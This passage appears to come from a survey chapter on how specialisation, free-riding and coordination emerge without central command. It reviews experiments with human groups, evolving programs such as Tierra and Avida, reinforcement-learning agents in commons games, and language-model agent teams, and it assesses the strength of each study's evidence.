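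A member who stops reacting may be helping the group, even if they look like a free-rider, because the others can then predict the sum more easily. But if everyone stops, the group gets stuck. At least one person in each large group said they had tried to outguess the others by deliberately moving their number in the wrong direction, to offset an overreaction they expected. Roberts and Goldstone calculated that the groups would have finished sooner without this.

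Their simulations suggest how strong and weak reactors might arise without a plan. Each simulated agent began with an adjustment of random size. It repeated this adjustment while the feedback stayed the same and reduced it when the feedback changed from "too low" to "too high" or vice versa. All agents followed the same rule, but their different starting adjustments made some react more than others. The simulated groups needed 10.3 rounds on average, close to the 10.5 that people needed with the same feedback. Groups using three other rules, which ignored such changes, needed 12 to 13.6 rounds.

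The evidence that these roles improved performance is limited. Only four groups had ten or more members, and their members' tendency to grow more different from game to game was statistically weak overall. All groups became faster with practice, so practice could have increased both the differences and the speed. For a stronger test, researchers could tell some members of a large group to keep still and compare that group with one given no such instruction. They should also check whether the same people hold back in game after game.

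### A tournament of copying strategies

The number game rewarded people for doing different things, but in other tasks one good solution works for everyone, and agents have to decide whether to look for it or copy it. In *Why Copy Others?* (2010), Rendell, Boyd and colleagues describe their computer tournament, which had a €10,000 prize for the best strategy and received 104 entries, mostly from academics.

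The simulated agents lived in an environment with 100 possible behaviours. A few paid well and most paid little, and any payoff could change from one round to the next. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

- *Innovate* gave it accurate information about a random behaviour it did not yet know.
- *Observe* gave it imperfect information about a behaviour that another agent was using.
- *Exploit* used a behaviour it already knew and was the only move that earned anything.

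Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round. When one died, agents with higher average earnings were more likely to produce its replacement, which usually inherited its parent's strategy. The strategies first competed in pairs, and then the ten best competed together under many conditions.

In general, strategies that copied more did better, which surprised the organisers. The winner, called *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing. Copying was no faster than any other move, since each took one round, and it was often useless. In the first stage, 53 per cent of observations added nothing new, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour it saw.

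Copying won because agents normally used the best behaviour they knew. If the average payoff of all behaviours is 10, innovating finds a behaviour worth 10 on average. With the distribution of payoffs in the tournament, an agent that knows two random behaviours and uses the better one earns 15 on average, and one that picks the best of five earns about 23. An observer therefore copies a behaviour that another agent has already filtered, even if the observer cannot see the payoff or judge who is successful. When Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation to remove this filtering, copying did badly.

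The winner also chose carefully when to learn and how far to trust old information. Successful strategies spent little time learning, and learned mainly when payoffs fell, a sign that the environment had changed. The top two estimated the present value of a known behaviour as

*w*(1 − *p*)^*i* + *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*),

where *w* is the payoff the agent remembers, *i* is the number of rounds since it learned this, *p* is the estimated chance of a change per round, and *m* is the average payoff of all behaviours. If a behaviour paid 30 ten rounds ago, the average is 10 and the chance of change is 5 per cent, the estimate is about 22.

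Populations that used only one of the successful strategies tended to earn less than those that used only a weaker one, because heavy copiers relied on others to find new behaviours. This resembles Rogers's paradox. In populations of pure copiers, new behaviours entered only through copying mistakes, and average payoffs fell when Rendell and colleagues removed the mistakes. Even without these mistakes, the winning strategy came first when it competed against strategies that innovated.

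### How much people copy

The tournament tested strategies that people designed, not how people behave. People may copy heavily when code and scores are public. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* found that at least half the lines were new in only 3.8 per cent of entries, and that entrants preferred to copy the current leader. Entrants who copy the leader get code already filtered by its score, much as copiers in the tournament got behaviour already filtered by another agent's choice.

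In other settings, people copy too little for their own good, which several independent laboratories had found according to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*. In the quiz experiment of *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, people who copied more scored higher if they could see information about others' success or prestige, but 68 of the 225 participants never copied. Even so, in 16 of the 20 groups with information about success, one person was copied more than ten times. Nobody appointed these people and they gave no instructions, so a group can acquire a central member without anyone delegating a task.

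*Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* notes that several experiments found less exploration in groups, as models predict if people free-ride by leaving exploration to others, but that the results overall are mixed.

### Agents that can talk, duplicate themselves or write plans

In the experiments with ants and traders, researchers chose the size of each group or how it formed, and specialisation changed as a result. This is good evidence that such conditions can cause specialisation without anyone in command. We can't infer from it what group size would matter for programs, because they can coordinate in ways that ants and silent students cannot.

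Talking would make the number game very easy. One member could offer to make all the adjustments while the others kept still, and 17 people might then do as well as two. But the traders had a chat room throughout, and most people in the groups of eight still ended up self-sufficient. For talking to help, someone has to think of a useful proposal, and others have to accept it and keep to it.

An agent that can duplicate itself could avoid some of the search for partners, because a pair that has learned to trade could be copied with both roles intact. Copies of only one member would be less useful, because they would all be good at the same thing. In the exchange experiment, two people of the second type could not gain by specialising and trading with each other. Duplication also changes the value of observing others, because a program copied with its notes starts with everything the original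 had learned, including its mistakes, whereas new agents in the tournament had to learn their behaviours.

Written plans could make roles last longer than the agents that first filled them. A newcomer could read that a group needs someone to make blue goods and start at once, whereas these experiments measured specialisation over weeks of tracking or dozens of rounds. A plan could also preserve a poor arrangement, such as the pairs of traders who were good at making the same colour. Researchers could test this by repeating the exchange experiment with groups of eight and giving half the groups a shared page for listing who makes what and who trades with whom.

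## Experiments with digital organisms and reinforcement-learning agents

Some programs start from random behaviour, or from little more than instructions for copying themselves. Unlike the traders in the exchange experiment, they have never read human text, so they bring no ideas about human organisations to a task. People still decide what these programs can do and what they gain from it, and these decisions can produce much of the result.

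### Programs that ran their neighbours' code

Thomas Ray described an early experiment of this kind in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). In his system, Tierra, short programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory and competed for space and processor time. Ray wrote the first program by hand, in 80 instructions. Copying sometimes introduced random errors, and when the memory filled up, the system removed programs, mostly the oldest. Ray set no task and gave no score. A type of program became common if it made copies faster than the system removed them.

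Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost their copying code, so they could not reproduce alone. But programs in Tierra find a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, so the short programs found and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. Ray called these programs parasites. They had less to copy than their hosts, so they reproduced faster.

A parasite could use a host's copying code without stopping the host from using it, but the two competed for memory, and the parasites' offspring took up space that the hosts' offspring could have used. When hosts became scarce, parasites had trouble finding the copying code they depended on and declined too.

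This dependence also left the parasites open to exploitation. Some full-length programs evolved copying code that, when a parasite ran it, changed the parasite's record of what to copy, so that the parasite's processor time went into copying the full-length program. After these "hyper-parasites" had eliminated the parasites, programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others of their own kind. Programs of 27 instructions then exploited these groups by seizing control of processors as they passed between members.

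A parasite ran whatever code it found, so none of these programs delegated anything. Ray's rules made parasitism possible by letting programs read and run one another's code but not overwrite it. If each program could have run only its own code, the 45-instruction parasites would have left no copies. File permissions in a shared folder have a similar effect, since they determine whose work an agent can come to depend on.

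### Raising the cost of switching tasks

In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality* (2012), Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues tested whether losing time when switching tasks leads to specialisation. They used Avida, a system in which self-copying programs can also perform small computing tasks. A program lost processor time when it changed tasks, and the researchers varied how much. Groups competed with one another, so a group benefited from completing its tasks efficiently.

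As the cost of switching tasks rose, more groups evolved a division of labour, as the theory of switching costs predicts. Because the researchers set the cost themselves, this is good evidence that the cost was responsible. They did not specify how the programs should divide the work. Some groups used messages, some used position, and some split a task into stages, with one program using another's result.

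When the penalty for switching tasks was very high, many programs lost the ability to do the tasks without other group members around them. Tierra's parasites also depended on other programs, but here the whole group benefited. This is probably because Goldsby and colleagues selected between groups, whereas Ray's programs competed individually. Agents that share an environment but are scored separately are closer to Ray's programs.

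### Agents that did not know about each other

Agents can interfere with one another without being aware of one another. In *Beyond Goal-Rationality*, Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis studied pairs of agents that could not perceive each other. Each agent had to collect two objects of its own, one on each side of a river. To cross, it needed a bridge made of two stones placed in the same spot. An agent could detect a half-built bridge but not who had built it, so the agents could affect each other through the river they shared.

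Collecting both objects was worth 1. Placing one stone cost 0.1 and placing two cost 0.3.

| Stones placed | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two by each agent | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One by each agent | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two by the first, none by the second | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Each "agent" was a population of 25 small neural networks. In every generation, three of them attempted the task, and a slightly altered offspring of the two best replaced the worst. Ten populations first evolved alone, and by generation 50,000 all ten had learned to build a bridge and collect both objects. Barnes and colleagues then combined them into 30 pairs, which evolved together for 1.5 million generations.

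In every pair, at least one agent changed what it had learned. Most often, one agent kept building the bridge while the other stopped and used its partner's. This is a kind of division of labour, but also free-riding. The builder still earned the 0.7 it would have earned alone, while the user earned 1.0 but gradually lost the ability to handle stones, so it would have failed if its partner had disappeared.

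Sharing the work would have given the pair a slightly higher total, 1.8 instead of 1.7, and it is also a Nash equilibrium. The agents seldom settled on it, perhaps because both began by placing two stones. An agent whose partner places two gains 0.3 by placing none, but only 0.2 by placing one. To share, both would have to cut back by one stone at about the same time.

Evolution was also less stable when two agents evolved together. In another 100 runs, which started from random networks, the best score in a population changed 150 times on average with two agents and 5 times with one. The paired runs lasted three times as long, so the changes were about nine times as frequent. A few very unstable pairs account for much of this difference, since the medians were 10 changes for pairs and 1 for single agents.

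Barnes and colleagues tried to steady the agents with what they called traditional action. They gave about one offspring in ten the population's median value for every connection strength, instead of breeding it from the best performers. The mean number of changes fell from 150 to 64 and the median from 10 to 7.5, without a significant change in the final scores. The evidence for this effect is modest, because the fall was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignored the possibility of a rise.

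Barnes (2021), in *Interference and Volatility in Evolutionary Agent-Based Systems*, reports a further remedy. In highly variable environments, paired agents reached their goals more often, and with less instability, if some of their neurons could adjust the activity of others. Barnes concludes that agents can reduce the effects of interference without knowing that other agents exist. But they can't change the rule that every agent can cross every bridge, which allows one agent to live off the other's work.

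### Foragers that changed roles

The bridge users could free-ride because Barnes and colleagues selected each agent for its own score. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2026) combined selection of individuals with selection of groups. Its simulated foragers lived in groups of up to 50. A forager that kept enough food for long enough produced an offspring, and one that ran short for too long died. Meanwhile, an algorithm compared whole groups over 2,000 generations. It adjusted the parts of the neural network that all members of a group shared and a program that determined how offspring differed from their parents.

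Foragers could get food by grazing, which they did by moving more slowly than the group's average, or by overlapping with a richer forager, whose food then flowed to them. A group's score was the food its members gained by grazing, minus what they used up in moving, plus a small bonus for long lives. It did not count exchange, which only moves food within the group.

Foragers nevertheless received more food through exchange as the generations passed. When Chaturvedi and colleagues ran the finished model for longer, with up to 250 foragers, some lived mainly by grazing and others mainly by exchange, in roughly stable proportions. But individual foragers kept switching roles, so this is not a division of labour. Chaturvedi and colleagues also distinguish it from permanent castes and suggest that a penalty for switching might make the roles last.

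The grazing rule accounts for part of this result. Suppose four foragers move at speeds of 2, 2, 2 and 10. The average is 4, so the three slow ones can graze and the fast one cannot. If all four move at 2, none is slower than average, so none gets food by grazing. A whole group can therefore never graze at once, whatever its members learn. The fast forager makes grazing possible for the others and can recover some of the food by bumping into them, which may be why exchange increased even though it did not count towards the score.

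Chaturvedi and colleagues' model has no stock of food that can run out, so it can't show that the roles would protect a shared resource. They still present the outcome as a way to avoid the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin such a resource by each taking as much as they can.

Replacing the evolved mutation program with random noise made little difference, but also replacing the shared network settings with random ones left the group with almost no gain. Most of the success therefore came from settings that the algorithm had selected because they benefited the group. Agents from different companies that meet in one environment would not have gone through this selection.

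### Harvesting apples

Reinforcement learning removes selection between groups, since each agent can learn from its own reward alone. In an influential early study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) placed such agents on a map with apples and rewarded each one only for the apples it collected. How fast apples grew back depended on how many were left nearby.

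| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

If the agents harvested everything in a patch, nothing grew there again until the game restarted after 1,000 steps. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Hitting an agent earned no reward, and aiming the beam took time.

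Perolat and colleagues measured the total harvest, how equally the agents shared it, how late in the game they were still finding apples, and how much of the time agents were in play rather than removed by the beam. The agents began by moving at random, and for about 900 games there were plenty of apples. As they became better at collecting them, they stripped the map so quickly that the total harvest fell to less than half of what they had gathered when moving at random.

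After about 1,500 games, agents began to use the beam on competitors when apples were scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful too. The harvest then recovered to slightly above its original level, because fewer agents were collecting at any one time. For example, if each of twelve agents is hit ten times in a game, each misses 250 of the 1,000 steps, so on average only nine are collecting. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the game ended.

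This interference happened to help the group, though no agent was trying to protect the apples. The agents also used the beam more than was good for the group. In a comparison of agents that had learned to use the beam with agents that had learned without it, an individual got a higher reward by using it, whatever the others did. The Nash equilibrium was therefore for every agent to use the beam, but the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not use it.

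In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map and harvested there without exhausting the apples, while the others stripped the rest. It collected more than they did from a smaller area. When all twelve agents had the beam, harvests were more unequal on maps with walled regions that had a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples inside. On maps with more entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

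The early lead faded when the walled regions were equally rich, but lasted when one region had more apples than the rest. The agents had the same abilities and the same kind of reward, so the lasting difference between owner and outsiders on the unequal map came from the map itself, the beam and the order in which the agents happened to learn. It was not a division of labour, because every agent did the same job.

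### Letting successful populations grow

The apple harvesters faced a fixed number of competitors, apart from those the beam removed. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) let this number change. They divided the agents into subpopulations that grew when their members earned high average rewards and shrank when they earned low ones. The method is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes made populations grow.

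As a population grows, a good way of earning rewards becomes crowded, as the two computing sites did in the congestion models, and agents have a reason to try something else. Leibo and colleagues compared their method with self-play, in which agents train with copies of themselves. In environments where specialists could produce more than generalists, the populations that grew and shrank were better at achieving this gain than those trained by self-play. Each agent still learned only from its own rewards. The researchers created the pressure to spread out by linking rewards to population size, and they chose environments in which specialising was an advantage.

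### Paying agents to do unrewarding jobs

Crowding may push agents into different jobs if each job rewards the agent doing it, but some jobs benefit only other agents. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, studied this problem in a simulated settlement. At every step, each agent chose to be a forager, hunter, cleaner or soldier. Hunting brought a larger reward than foraging but required several hunters close together. Cleaners removed waste that reduced their neighbours' rewards, and soldiers stopped raids that could take everything, but neither job brought any reward.

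The agents learned which job had given them the highest average reward and usually chose that one. Without any further rule, they all became foragers. None cleaned or guarded, and hardly any discovered hunting, because at least five agents had to try it at the same time.

Yaman and colleagues then added a table of transfers between neighbours, which they call a social norm. For every pair of jobs, the table sets how much an agent in one job gives to, or takes from, an agent in the other. Transfers only move what agents already have, so an agent with nothing can't give. A search program started with a random table, changed it slightly, and kept the change if the group's average payoff, minus a small penalty for each rule, rose. The penalty favoured simple norms.

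In a settlement with waste but no raids, one of the resulting norms had only two rules. Hunters took 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and gave 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters would receive 4.8 per step, while each hunter would give up 0.60 of the 6 that hunting yields. If the cleaner left to hunt, waste could build up until it cancelled the whole 6. When Yaman and colleagues added raids, soldiers also received transfers under the norms.

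The settlement then had cleaners or soldiers where it needed them, spread out so that the areas they served overlapped little. Yaman and colleagues compared the average payoff under the norm with that under four alternatives. Assigning every agent a fixed job with full knowledge of the map gave the highest payoff, and the norm came closest to it. Agents that learned to maximise their neighbours' payoffs, with or without their own, did better than selfish agents without a norm but worse than selfish agents paid under the norm.

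In a second game, agents shared a pasture and could graze it greedily, graze it with restraint, or work to make the grass grow faster. In two of the game's five versions, few searches found a simple norm that kept the pasture alive (4 of 30 in one and 7 of 30 in the other).

No agent in the settlement commands the others, but much of the organisation comes from outside the agents. The researchers wrote the list of jobs, so the agents could only fill roles that already existed. The search program chose norms by the group's average payoff, which no agent was trying to increase. The agents also had to make the transfers. If paying were voluntary, a hunter could keep its 0.60 and leave the other seven to pay the cleaner, and if all eight did this, nobody would clean. Yaman and colleagues assume that a further norm makes everyone take part, citing experiments and field studies of people. The model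 therefore explains how payments can sustain a division of labour once agents are bound to make them, but not how independent agents would come to be bound.

### A hierarchy of influence

In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles to a target, to see whether leaders and followers would appear. The agents earned 1,000 points when the box arrived and smaller rewards for pushing it and moving it closer. They lost points for collisions and for leaving the area.

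Each agent could see the positions and speeds of the other two. Chen and colleagues measured how much one agent depended on another by calculating how strongly a small change in the second agent's state would change the first agent's action. An agent's score was the others' total dependence on it minus its total dependence on them. For example, if agents 2 and 3 depend on agent 1 with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and agent 1 depends on them with strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, agent 1's score is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. The three scores always add up to zero. Chen and colleagues called the agent with the highest score the leader.

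In one trained team, agent 1, which started right behind the box, had the highest score for the first 12 of 50 steps. Agent 2 led while the team steered the box between two obstacles, and agent 1 led again on the final stretch. When the target was moved to the other side, agent 3 took agent 2's place in the middle phase. In some teams retrained from different random starting points, agent 1 led throughout, while in others the lead changed with the phase of the task.

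Nobody assigned these patterns, and they show that influence within a team can be unequal and can shift as the task changes. Calling them a hierarchy is more doubtful, because the method counts any difference between two scores as a hierarchy. Three continuous scores are almost never exactly equal, so even untrained networks would nearly always have a leader by this definition. Comparing trained teams with untrained ones would show how much of the inequality came from learning the task.

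It is also unclear what the influence consists of. The agents lost 50 points for colliding, so they had reason to watch any agent that might get in their way. An agent may therefore influence another strongly without leading it, just as a driver who pulls out in front of a cyclist does. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the changes of leader within a run to "effort", by which they mean learning. But the team had already been trained before these runs, so the changes more likely reflect where the agents and the box were at the time.

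None of this amounts to delegation, because an agent in this experiment could only move in one of four directions or stay still, so it could not assign work. Agent 2 may have relied on agent 1 to keep pushing, but that is not delegation either, since it would have relied on a motor in the same way.

Researchers could look for delegation by giving each agent more work than it can do alone and a few signals with no built-in meaning. If one agent learned to send signals that determined which parts of the job the others did, and left those parts to them, it would have begun to delegate. The researchers could check this by scrambling the signals. If the signals had been dividing the work, some parts should now go undone and others be done twice. Researchers could also swap the agents' starting positions to see whether the same agent kept directing the others or whether any agent in that position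 would.

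## Experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents can divide up work and write rules within minutes of starting. In every experiment with them, however, much of the organisation may come from the prompt and tools, and whatever the agents add may still be behaviour they learned in training.

### Ten copies that must not agree

Copies of one model tend to react alike, which is a handicap when a group needs its members to do different things. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this with a version of a number game that Roberts and Goldstone had run with students. In the game, members who cannot talk to each other try to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. Riedl's agents played in groups of ten without knowing the group's size, and were told only whether the sum was too high or too low.

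Suppose the target is 73 and all ten agents always choose the same number. Their sum is always a multiple of ten, so they can alternate between 70 and 80 forever. They would reach the target if three agents chose 8 and the other seven chose 7, but the feedback doesn't indicate which three should choose 8.

In 7,150 preliminary runs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Riedl also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found that raising it from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about half.

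The main experiment used 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first prompt, the plain one, contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The third kept the personas and told each agent to think about what the others might do and how its own choice might affect the group.

To distinguish agents that complement one another from agents that merely fluctuate, Riedl then looked for *synergy*, information that several agents' guesses provide together but none provides alone. Suppose two agents independently guess high or low with equal probability, and their sum is right only if one guesses high and the other low. Someone who knows both guesses can predict with certainty whether the pair will succeed, but knowing only one gives no better than an even chance.

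He used three measures of this kind. The first takes two agents at a time and estimates how far their present guesses predict their next ones jointly but not separately. The second concerns the whole group:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

Here *V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is positive, the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what the individual guesses give. When several agents share the same information, the sum counts it more than once, so *S* can be negative even in a group with synergy. The third measure estimates how well the guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error, and whether all three predict it better than the best two.

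Riedl checked these results against shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, which removed any lasting roles. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time, which preserved each agent's own pattern but broke its connection to the others. Riedl used a separate statistical model to test whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others and whether agents changed their guesses at different rates.

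All three prompts produced signs of synergy, but with the plain prompt the differences between agents came from random variation and drift. Personas gave the agents lasting differences, and the instruction to think about others strengthened them. The guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. Their guesses predicted it no better than those of the best two alone, so Riedl concludes that the agents were mostly aligning with the shared feedback rather than forming more elaborate arrangements.

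The prompts did not significantly change how often groups succeeded. Riedl found that groups with both synergy and redundancy, meaning information that agents share, succeeded more often, but neither predicted success on its own. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) restates this as evidence that coordination needs a balance between integration and differentiation. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for a link to performance is weak. Riedl estimated that the added instruction improved success by increasing synergy, but the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. On the group-wide measure, only about 3.5 per cent of groups had individually significant results, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance, although the pooled result was highly significant.

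There is fairly good evidence that a prompt can make copies of one model behave in lastingly different ways, but much less evidence that these differences help them. The experimenter also assigned the initial differences, and the agents then turned irrelevant biographies into consistent ways of playing. One agent, for example, justified starting near the middle by citing its experience of corralling cattle.

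Three of the four other models that Riedl tried succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to escape the cycle of overshooting and undershooting. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck in an endless loop as it tried to reconcile its own search strategy with the group's feedback. Thinking about other agents can therefore itself hinder coordination. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may avoid such loops.

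### Which tasks reward a team

Riedl did not test whether ten agents do better than one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They assigned one of five structures in each:

- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose separate results the system combined;
- a centralised team with a coordinator;
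- a decentralised team whose members exchanged messages as peers;
- a hybrid with both a coordinator and messages between peers.

Teams and single agents had the same prompts, tools and total compute, so each agent in a larger team had less compute.

| Task | Structure | Change in score compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
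| Planning in a game | All four team structures | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.8 per cent would raise a score of 30 to about 54, and a loss of 70 per cent would lower it to 9.

The difference depends largely on how well the task divides. One agent can look up a company's revenue while another examines its debts, but in a sequential plan each step depends on the ones before it. A single agent can use its whole history, while members of a team have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. Simon's account of nearly independent parts also suggests that how well the task divides should matter.

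Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where it already scored above about 45 per cent. There was less left to gain, and coordination still took effort. Tasks that required many tools also suited teams poorly, because each member had too small a share of the computing to use the tools well.

Kim and colleagues found that a central coordinator limited the damage from mistakes. By their measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, because nobody checked an agent's mistake before it reached the final result, while teams with a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times.

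Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance on held-out data, so the 45 per cent threshold is a rough guide. The model was better at ranking the structures, and picked the best one in 87 per cent of held-out configurations. Because the researchers assigned the structures, their results indicate where a coordinator would be useful, but not whether agents would produce one themselves.

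### A thousand programmers without a manager

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Microsoft Research that ran up to 1,024 agents on one programming job without a coordinator. All the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and within each run their prompts differed only in the worker ID.

The jobs came from ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. They can run the original to study its behaviour but cannot read its code or use the internet. Hidden tests measure how closely the new program matches the old one. Zhan and colleagues chose the five hardest of the 200 jobs: the video software FFmpeg, the molecular simulator gromacs, the document converter pandoc, the programming language PHP and the code indexer ctags. Each run lasted six hours.

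The agents kept their code in a shared Git repository, which records every version and detects conflicting changes. They could message the whole team or one agent. They also had a shared board for short notes about what they had confirmed, what had failed and what they were working on.

The prompt set out a work cycle for every agent:

1. Run the original program to find something that still needs building.
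2. Post a claim to that area on the board.
3. Write the code.
4. Compare its behaviour with the original's.
5. Merge the code into the shared main version, resolving any conflict.
6. Post a summary and start again.

The agents were therefore instructed to claim tasks, and to message each other directly when two were about to edit the same thing, so neither practice emerged on its own. Automatic messages restarted agents that had been idle for ten minutes. Forty-five minutes before the end, all agents received an automatic message to stop adding features.

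The prompt described the workers as equal coders and required each to finish every step of its own work. It did not mention reviewers or integrators, who combine other workers' code into the main version. Some workers began to review and merge code for others, which added to the instructions and partly departed from them.

| Agents | Cooperation reported | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Workers agreed on how modules should connect and then built them separately. One worker changed its task after discussing an overlap. | gromacs, FFmpeg |
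| 32 | Workers approved a contribution, then withdrew approval when another worker found an error. The author fixed it, peers reviewed it again, and one of them merged it. | PHP |
| 128 | Workers chose reviewers with relevant experience and returned to them later. Some handed merging over to a peer. | pandoc, for the merging procedure |
| 1,024 | Several workers acted as integrators. An author could ask several of them and use the first valid reply. Workers with the same expertise took over after a peer's failed attempt. | pandoc |

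An agent that hands its code to an integrator is delegating, and an integrator that spends much of its time integrating other agents' code is a coordinator, although it has no authority over them.

Two workers on pandoc developed their merging procedure by trial and error. At first, the code's author updated and tested it, then sent that exact version to a peer, who checked and merged it. Other workers adopted the procedure. After some failures, workers agreed that the peer should do all the updating, testing, checking and merging.

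An instrumental explanation is possible, because merging gets harder as a group grows. Suppose every worker merges once an hour and needs five minutes to test its code first. In a group of 8, the others make about 0.6 merges during those five minutes, so the test is often still valid when it finishes. In a group of 128 they make about 11, and in a group of 1,024 about 85. In the larger groups, the main version changes faster than workers can test against it, so an integrator that handles several contributions together could save everyone time.

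Training is an equally plausible explanation for the integrators. The prompt had workers submit code through pull requests, a standard way to let others review a change before it is merged. GPT-5.6 Sol has very likely learned from many public projects with reviewers and maintainers. To separate the explanations, researchers could give a large group a tool that merges and tests code instantly. If integrators still appeared, training would probably explain them better than the difficulty of merging.

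The workers differed in start time as well as ID. To reduce competition for tasks, Zhan and colleagues started one agent every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every three seconds after that, so the last of the 1,024 began about an hour and three-quarters after the first. Early workers had time to gain experience that later ones lacked, and this may have affected which agents became specialists.

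The evidence that roles emerge as groups grow is weaker than it may appear from the table. Zhan and colleagues drew the evidence from selected records and did not count how many workers had a role or how long they kept it. The examples also come from different programs, which could explain some of the differences. Larger groups also produce more behaviour from which to pick examples. If one worker in a hundred happened to start merging code for others, a group of 8 would include such a worker about 8 per cent of the time, and a group of 1,024 almost always. A better test would measure the share of merging done by the busiest workers in each group and compare it with the share expected by chance.

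The test scores are more systematic.

| Agents | Mean share of tests passed, five programs | Share passed, pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | |
| 32 | 26.52% | |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | | 55.06% |

Adding agents helps less in larger groups. Between 8 and 32 agents, each additional agent raised the mean score by about 0.24 percentage points, compared with about 0.02 between 32 and 128. On pandoc, the first 127 additional agents raised the score by about 17 points, and the next 896 raised it by 4. Small differences may be due to chance, because Zhan and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

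Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, the run with 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests by the 30-minute check, when only about 60 of its agents had started. The 32-agent group reached this level by 60 minutes and the 8-agent group by 90. The single agent had not reached it after two hours.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues fixed the time limit and let total computing grow with the number of agents. Allowing for the staggered start, the single agent had 6 hours of working time, the 128 agents had about 700 agent-hours in total, and the 1,024 agents had about 4,800. The experiment therefore shows that more agents can achieve more before a deadline, but not that a team uses computing better than one agent would. A single agent working for several weeks might have passed more tests than any of the groups. The jobs also suited teams by Kim and colleagues' criteria,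 since the single agent scored below 45 per cent on average and different workers could build different features of a program.

### Agents that pay for the right to act

The programmers in Agensh shared one goal and had no individual rewards, so nobody needed to pay an integrator. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own wealth and used an auction to decide which one acted. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" of the 1990s, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people use knowledge no central planner could gather.

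All the agents run on the same unchanging language model. An agent consists of a prompt for deciding when to offer to act, a prompt for what to do when it acts, a fixed bid and an amount of wealth. At each step, the agents that offer to act enter an auction. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, does its part of the task and keeps any reward that its action brings. The first winner's bid goes to the system because no agent acted before it.

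For example, suppose a planner bids 2, an executor 5 and a verifier 6 to work on a maths problem in that order, and a correct final answer earns a reward of 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives if the answer is right | Profit if right | Profit if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 from the executor | +3 | +3 |
| Executor | 5 | 6 from the verifier | +1 | +1 |
| Verifier | 6 | 10 from the task | +4 | −6 |

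At first, only the verifier loses from a wrong answer. But a verifier that keeps accepting bad work will go bankrupt, while one that bids only when the work looks sound will survive. An executor that does bad work then finds no buyer and loses the 5 it paid the planner. Losses and profits therefore move back along the chain to the agents whose work caused them. Payment also gives agents a reason to do useful early steps that earn no reward directly, a reason that helpers who could not charge for their answers lacked.

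Agents also pay a periodic rent, so idle ones lose wealth. The system removes an agent that runs out of money and may replace it with a version whose prompt addresses its failures. Qi and colleagues call this exploration. The system also occasionally copies the richest agent with slight changes, which they call exploitation.

A newcomer bids slightly more than its highest competitor in its first auction, so it gets at least one chance to act. After that, its bid never changes. Agents whose bids exceed what they earn go bankrupt, while profitable agents have offspring that bid slightly more. Bids in the population therefore rise towards the value of acting, although no agent calculates that value. Qi and colleagues prove this under favourable assumptions, including stable payoffs and a continuing chance that a nearly ideal specialist will appear. They also let the language model choose the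 bids, but the fixed rule worked better.

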